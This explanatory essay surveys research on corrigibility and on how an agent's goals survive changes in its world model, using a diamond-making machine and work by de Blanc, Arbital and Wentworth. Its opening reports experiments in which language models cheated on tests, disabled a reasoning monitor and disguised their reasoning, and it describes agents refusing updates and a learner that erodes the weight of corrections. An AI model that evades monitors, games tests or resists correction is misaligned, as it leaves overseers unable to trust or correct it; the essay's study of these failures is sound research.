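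In another test, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test environments, while standard agents refused in 94% to 95%. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% of the time where fruit was scarce.

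In the last experiment, three language models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17% of the time. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable it, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The rates fell to 1% and 0.1%, though the models still cheated about as often.

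This is weaker evidence than the grid results. The new prompt directly forbids disabling the monitor, and it leaves out an earlier instruction to avoid getting caught. The models may simply have followed the wording.

### Who may correct the agent, and what remains afterwards

All these designs assume that someone has already chosen the button, the user or the channel. Hudson leaves open who may send updates and what those updates may change, and warns that the wrong people could redirect an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to a private one. Choosing who may send updates is harder if the machine can be copied or sold. If its channel belongs to "my owner", a copy in another building may accept updates from someone else, just as a copied goal about "my vault" may concern a different vault. If the channel names the original designers, they will still control the machine after they sell it.

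Researchers also disagree about the criteria. Thorstad requires an agent to obey shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. He drops the rule against causing such requests, because encouraging its own shutdown may be good if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

An agent can also be willing to accept correction but unable to learn from it. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on agentic safety, describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. Its self-modifications gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections to almost nothing. It never resists a correction, and its learning code still runs, but the same correction changes it less and less. Wang and colleagues propose reserving some capacity for future corrections that ordinary optimisation can't use up.

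Hudson suggests that changing an agent's goal is equivalent to shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. On that view, a diamond machine that accepts gems as its new goal no longer exists, so it has kept nothing. Its willingness to accept correction, which Demski and colleagues would describe as trust in humans, might survive the change, but recursive corrigibility doesn't guarantee this. It restricts the agents that the machine creates, not the goals that its correctors install, so they could install a goal that makes it resist every later update, and the machine would accept it.

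### The verdict on the five changes

For a diamond machine with a recursively corrigible goal, the verdict depends on who proposes the change:

| Change | If the machine is choosing for itself | If the designers send it through the proper channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Installs it if it expects more diamonds and the new version stays correctable | Accepts |
| 2. Rescaled utility | Indifferent if the penalty for uncorrectable successors is rescaled too | Accepts |
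| 3. Added requirement | Refuses if it would lose diamonds | Accepts |
| 4. New physics | Needs a translation of *u* and of "proper channel" | Accepts their translation, right or wrong |
| 5. Corrected target | Refuses | Accepts, even if its prior left out gems |

A machine with utility indifference would make similar choices, except that it would install a faster planner that ignored the button if this gained it even one diamond.

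Rescaling matters here because the penalty has a fixed size. Suppose a correctable successor would make 40 diamonds and an uncorrectable one 100. With a penalty of 101 for building the uncorrectable one, the machine compares 40 with −1 and builds the correctable one. If 2*u* + 3 replaces *u* and the penalty stays the same, it compares 83 with 102 and builds the uncorrectable one.

The machine accepts the corrected target because of where the update came from, without needing evidence that the designers meant gems. It would also accept the rewrite that would make it value only paperclips if someone sent it through the same channel.

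## Goals when the agent's picture of the world changes

When its theory of physics changes, a corrigible agent built to make diamonds accepts whatever translation of its goal its designers send, even if the translation is wrong. The other theories either leave this change out of their models or assume that someone has already translated the goal. They compare utility functions defined over the same set of outcomes, but a better theory of matter replaces that set.

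### A utility function with nothing to score

A utility function only works on descriptions of the world in the terms it was defined for. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around a house, with a utility function defined over everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster then upgrades the robot's model of the world to particle physics. The utility function can't evaluate particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

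Arbital describes a diamond maximiser whose failure is harder to notice than a crash. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent with vast computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. The variant considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, so its utility function can always count type-6 (carbon) atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its camera. It then tries to maximise the diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

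Letting the machine believe in nuclei doesn't help if *u* assigns zero utility to every universe without type-6 atoms. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure of nuclear physics and has two plans. The first makes 1,000 diamonds if nuclear physics is true and one type-6 diamond if it is false. The second makes nothing if nuclear physics is true and 10 type-6 diamonds if it is false. The machine chooses the second plan because it values the first at 0.001 and the second at 0.01, even though the first would almost certainly make 1,000 diamonds.

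The realistic agent avoids this problem by scoring percepts, but that makes its goal about those signals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc rejects that solution because designers care about the world itself. Hibbard's utility functions score a learned model of the world, but they stop working if the agent replaces that model with one that describes the world in different terms.

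### De Blanc's map between old and new states

De Blanc keeps the old utility function and looks for a map, φ, that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state *s* by translating it back:

u_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × u(o)

Here φ(o | s) is the probability with which the map sends *s* to the old state *o*.

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and that state produces a signal. The two models can be compared because they use the same actions and signals.

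The map should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. It should match the models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if their structures are nearly the same. De Blanc justifies this on the grounds that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

To measure the resemblance, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into old terms, applying the old model to predict an action's result, and translating that result back should give the same answer as the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce the same signals. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new model is certain of a result to which the translated prediction gives probability *q*, the mismatch is log₂(1/q) bits,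 which is zero when *q* is 1 and one bit when *q* is 1/2. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It settled on several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the match in this table. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

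| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor. The fit between the models is imperfect elsewhere. A step right from the new middle cell always leads to the fourth cell, but mapping the step to the old model and back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%, a mismatch of about 1.5 bits.

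### What a good fit leaves undecided

De Blanc considers the right end the most plausible translation, but allows that the agent might perhaps stand one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. Both answers fit the old utilities. The designers might have wanted a guard beside a door at the right end or a guard three steps from the left wall, which are the same place in the four-cell model. The program chose the right end because of the signal there, and would have done so whichever the designers meant.

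The example also contains a tie. Swapping left and right leaves both corridors unchanged, so a map that sends the middle cell entirely to the old second cell must fit exactly as well as one that sends it entirely to the old third cell. De Blanc's best map sends it 50% to each. The 50% is a compromise about what the cell is worth, not doubt about where the agent is. The choice between these maps makes no difference to an agent that wants the right end, but it can change what other agents do. Suppose the goal was the old third cell, the agent is in the new middle cell, and a step right reduces utility by 0.6. Under the split, staying is worth about 0.5 and moving is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. If the middle cell counts as the old second cell, staying is worth nothing, so the agent moves.

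When two maps between the old and new models fit equally well, the choice between them can change what the machine makes. Suppose both models contain diamonds and perfect fakes, which respond identically to every action and produce identical signals. Matching new diamonds with old diamonds fits perfectly, but so does matching new fakes with old diamonds. The method ignores names, so they can't break the tie. If the machine uses the second match, it makes fakes instead of diamonds.

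Even a unique best map can be bad, because the measure of fit gives no extra weight to the distinctions the agent cares about. Suppose the successor's theory predicts almost everything better but has a single term, "hard clear stone", where the old theory distinguished diamond from cubic zirconia. The best map might send that term to diamond and zirconia with equal probability, which makes each stone worth 0.5. If the same energy yields either 10 diamonds or 50 zirconias, the successor values these at 5 and 25, so it makes the zirconias, which the old machine would value at zero.

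De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests that in practice, programmers could specify a family of possible models, write a utility function for one they understand, and translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then never have to revise its goal within that family, though a theory outside it would still cause a crisis.

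### Giving the parts the value of the whole

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should value Y as it valued X. Suppose someone values warmth in the world for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair that there is no real heat, but according to the article, this despair follows from physics only if they also judge that heat is worth having only as a basic ingredient of the universe. Under the default rule, a warm summer is still better than a cold winter, and nuclei with six protons replace type-6 atoms in the diamond machine's goal.

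The rule doesn't explain how a program could find Y, and Arbital reports that nobody has a formula for this. One suggestion is to store a search procedure instead of a label. The procedure might look for things that contain six each of three kinds of smaller part and are bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent would rerun the search whenever its model changed, so the goal specification would stay the same while the category it picked out changed. But if the three kinds of part are electrons, protons and neutrons, whoever writes the search has, perhaps without noticing, excluded carbon-14, which has eight neutrons.

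Sometimes something the agent values has more than one counterpart in its new picture of the world. If people had valued the "warmth" of chilli peppers and fireplaces as one thing, they would discover that it had two unrelated physical causes. They could then value both or change their minds about one of them. In other cases, the nearest counterpart is the wrong one. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and valued the fluid itself. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but few people who enjoyed warmth would want to transfer their feelings to electricity. Arbital's alternative is to translate the feeling about warmth that came before the false theory.

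Arbital recommends the rule as a matter of values and doesn't claim that consistency requires it. An agent that values particle motion as it once valued warmth is consistent, and so is one that has stopped caring about warmth, and neither wants to become the other. The argument is meant to persuade people whose intuitions are still unsettled. It wouldn't affect a diamond machine whose *u* already gives zero to every nuclear universe, so the designers would have to build in the rescue before the machine needed it.

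### Hidden variables in a person's model

The designers' own idea of a diamond is also part of a model, the one in their heads. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are examples. People want even strangers they will never hear of to be happy, not just to look happy.

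Suppose an AI learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. If only some of the pictures show a mass killing, the AI may conclude that the person wants such killings kept out of the news. It has learned to raise the person's estimate of how good the world is. This seems obviously mistaken, but that judgment assumes that something in the world makes the estimate right or wrong. There may be no such thing if, for example, the person wants ghosts to be happy.

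Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts a person's model may predict the world badly, but if it uses its own better model, that model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs. Watching the person doesn't resolve this, because people act on their estimates, and their choices don't show how they value things they can't affect.

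An ontological crisis is the same problem, except that both models belong to one agent at different times. Wentworth doubts that it always has a solution. He is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because looking at one tree helps predict what others are like, and an alien with a very different model could discover that pattern too.

### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this idea exact. Their theorem is about any two agents, who can be a parent and its successor. It starts from two assumptions about a pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂:

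- **Agreement.** Both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** In each model, once the latent variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

The parent can then be sure that its latent variable is a function of the successor's, whatever latent variable the successor uses, if and only if a third condition holds:

- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the parent's latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

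A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. You can determine the temperature from any small region of the gas, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

The proof starts from mediation, which means that everything X₁ and X₂ have in common passes through the successor's variable. Redundancy means that the parent's variable is part of what they have in common, so the successor's variable must determine it. Conversely, the successor might use X₁ as its latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. The parent's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂.

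The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, the successor's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the parent's. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. From the second batch, one can nearly always tell which side was more common in the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

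For the diamond machine, let X₁ and X₂ be two chips from the same stone. Either chip reveals whether the stone is diamond, so redundancy holds. Mediation fails for "diamond" alone, because the chips also share impurities and a mix of isotopes. But the first half of the proof requires only that the parent's variable satisfy redundancy and the successor's satisfy mediation. So if the successor's theory explains everything the two chips have in common, it must contain enough information to identify diamond, whatever terms it uses. This could supply the kind of mapping between languages that the trust lemma assumes.

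The theorem does not help with the perfect fakes, because nobody can tell from a chip which kind of stone it came from. It also covers only observations on which the two theories agree, but scientists often adopt a new theory because it predicts something different. A given pair of observables may not have a natural latent. Even when one exists, the agents have to work out which of their terms refer to it.

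Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser definition of a natural latent, under which the observables don't have to determine its value. In August 2025, shortly before the paper, they published a post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, arguing that whenever a looser natural latent exists, so does one that the observables nearly determine. A reader gave an example in which temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, each nearly reveals whether the temperature is above that point. The post offered a proof of the general claim, but one step turned out to be invalid.

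In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof, developed with language models and checked in Lean, that the total error can grow by a factor of at most 1,771. Others have since reduced this bound to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. If the initial error is 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 allows it to grow to 0.96 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a yes-or-no variable, while a factor of 2 allows only 0.02 bits.

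It is less clear how well this mathematics fits everyday concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that existing work has too few precise examples and connects the mathematics to them too loosely.

### Which stones count as diamonds

Arbital accepts any crisp definition of diamond, provided that maximising it wouldn't produce something we don't consider diamond. Its own definition, with the four carbon bonds, gives these verdicts:

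| Candidate | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Crystal of carbon-14 | Yes, until its atoms decay |
| Lonsdaleite, whose carbon atoms form a hexagonal lattice | Yes, since each atom has the same four bonds |
| Silicon crystal with the same lattice as diamond | No |
| Neopentane, a gas with five carbon atoms per molecule | One atom in five |
| Diamond in a computer simulation | No, since it contains no nuclei |

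The neopentane result looks like a flaw in the definition, but it probably does little harm, because almost every atom in a large diamond counts. Neither the lattices nor the gas requires new physics. The old theory already included atoms and bonds, so *u* already classified them, and a translation only has to preserve that classification.

Carbon-14 is different because the old theory had no term for neutrons. Its atoms form the same bonds as other carbon, so a map like de Blanc's would probably send them to type 6. The match is slightly worse than for ordinary carbon because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, which a theory of unchanging atoms can't explain. The decay also affects the machine's choices, because utility depends on how long each atom keeps its four bonds. A carbon-14 atom lasts a little over 8,000 years on average, and when it decays, its four neighbours lose a carbon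 bond and stop counting too. The machine would therefore prefer ordinary carbon even if it counted both. But if it had only carbon-14, it would still need to know whether a carbon-14 crystal was worth making.

Arbital compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees. If we describe persons in terms of brain regions and abilities, chimpanzees have some of these and lack others. We could agree on all those facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter.

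Simulated diamonds raise a similar difficulty. If physicists discovered that our universe was a computation, Arbital's default rule would let ordinary diamonds keep their value. The machine would then need a reason to treat a simulated diamond in a laboratory's computer differently, since both would consist of computation. There may be a good reason, but it would have to come from outside physics, for example from the designers' wish for something they could hold.

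### No translation, several, or one the old agent would reject

Whether an old concept has a counterpart in the new picture of the world is largely a matter of fact, once someone has chosen how close a match has to be. Discoveries about diamonds seem unlikely to leave the machine with nothing to count, but a machine that served ghosts might find nothing that matches its concept of them. What it should do then is a question about values. It could give up the goal, serve whatever most resembled ghosts, or return to an earlier concern that had led people to care about ghosts.

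Dai suspects that people may be in this position. In everyday life we treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and our values are about those kinds. Particle physics contains none of them. Dai thinks that a translation must follow some principle to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, but that evolution may have left our values too much of a hodgepodge for any such principle to exist. One reader replied that there are too many acceptable translations. Both could be right, since there might be many translations that preserve our ordinary choices and no principle for preferring one.

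If several translations fit equally well, further facts sometimes show which is right. A new instrument might distinguish the perfect fakes from diamonds, or records might show that the corridor's designers wanted a guard at the door. But programmers who had never heard of neutrons had no opinion about carbon-14 for anyone to discover. *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* raises this difficulty for systems that learn to translate from people's answers to factual questions. If the translation depends on our values and the answers contain no information about them, that information must come from somewhere else. A reader replied that it comes from assuming there is a true boundary between the cases, but for carbon-14 that assumption would take the place of a value judgment.

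When the candidates recommend different plans, Arbital proposes that the machine ask its programmers instead of averaging the candidates as de Blanc's map does for the middle cell. But the machine may no longer be able to identify its programmers if its definition of them also relied on the old physics. A reader objected that the process that first taught the machine what a programmer was could teach it again under the new theory. This seems right if the machine learned the concept from experience, but not if someone coded it in terms of atoms.

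The zirconia case has a unique best translation, but the old machine would reject it. Anyone can check this objection by scoring the successor's plans with *u*, because the old theory describes both kinds of stone correctly. The remedy may be technical, such as adding the missing distinction to the new model. But the old machine's approval is a less useful test where its theory was wrong. If *u* gives zero to every universe with nuclei, the old machine has no reason to prefer a successor that makes diamonds there to one that makes graphite. Deciding that the diamond-making successor has kept the goal means overruling the specification as written, based on a judgment about what the goal was for.
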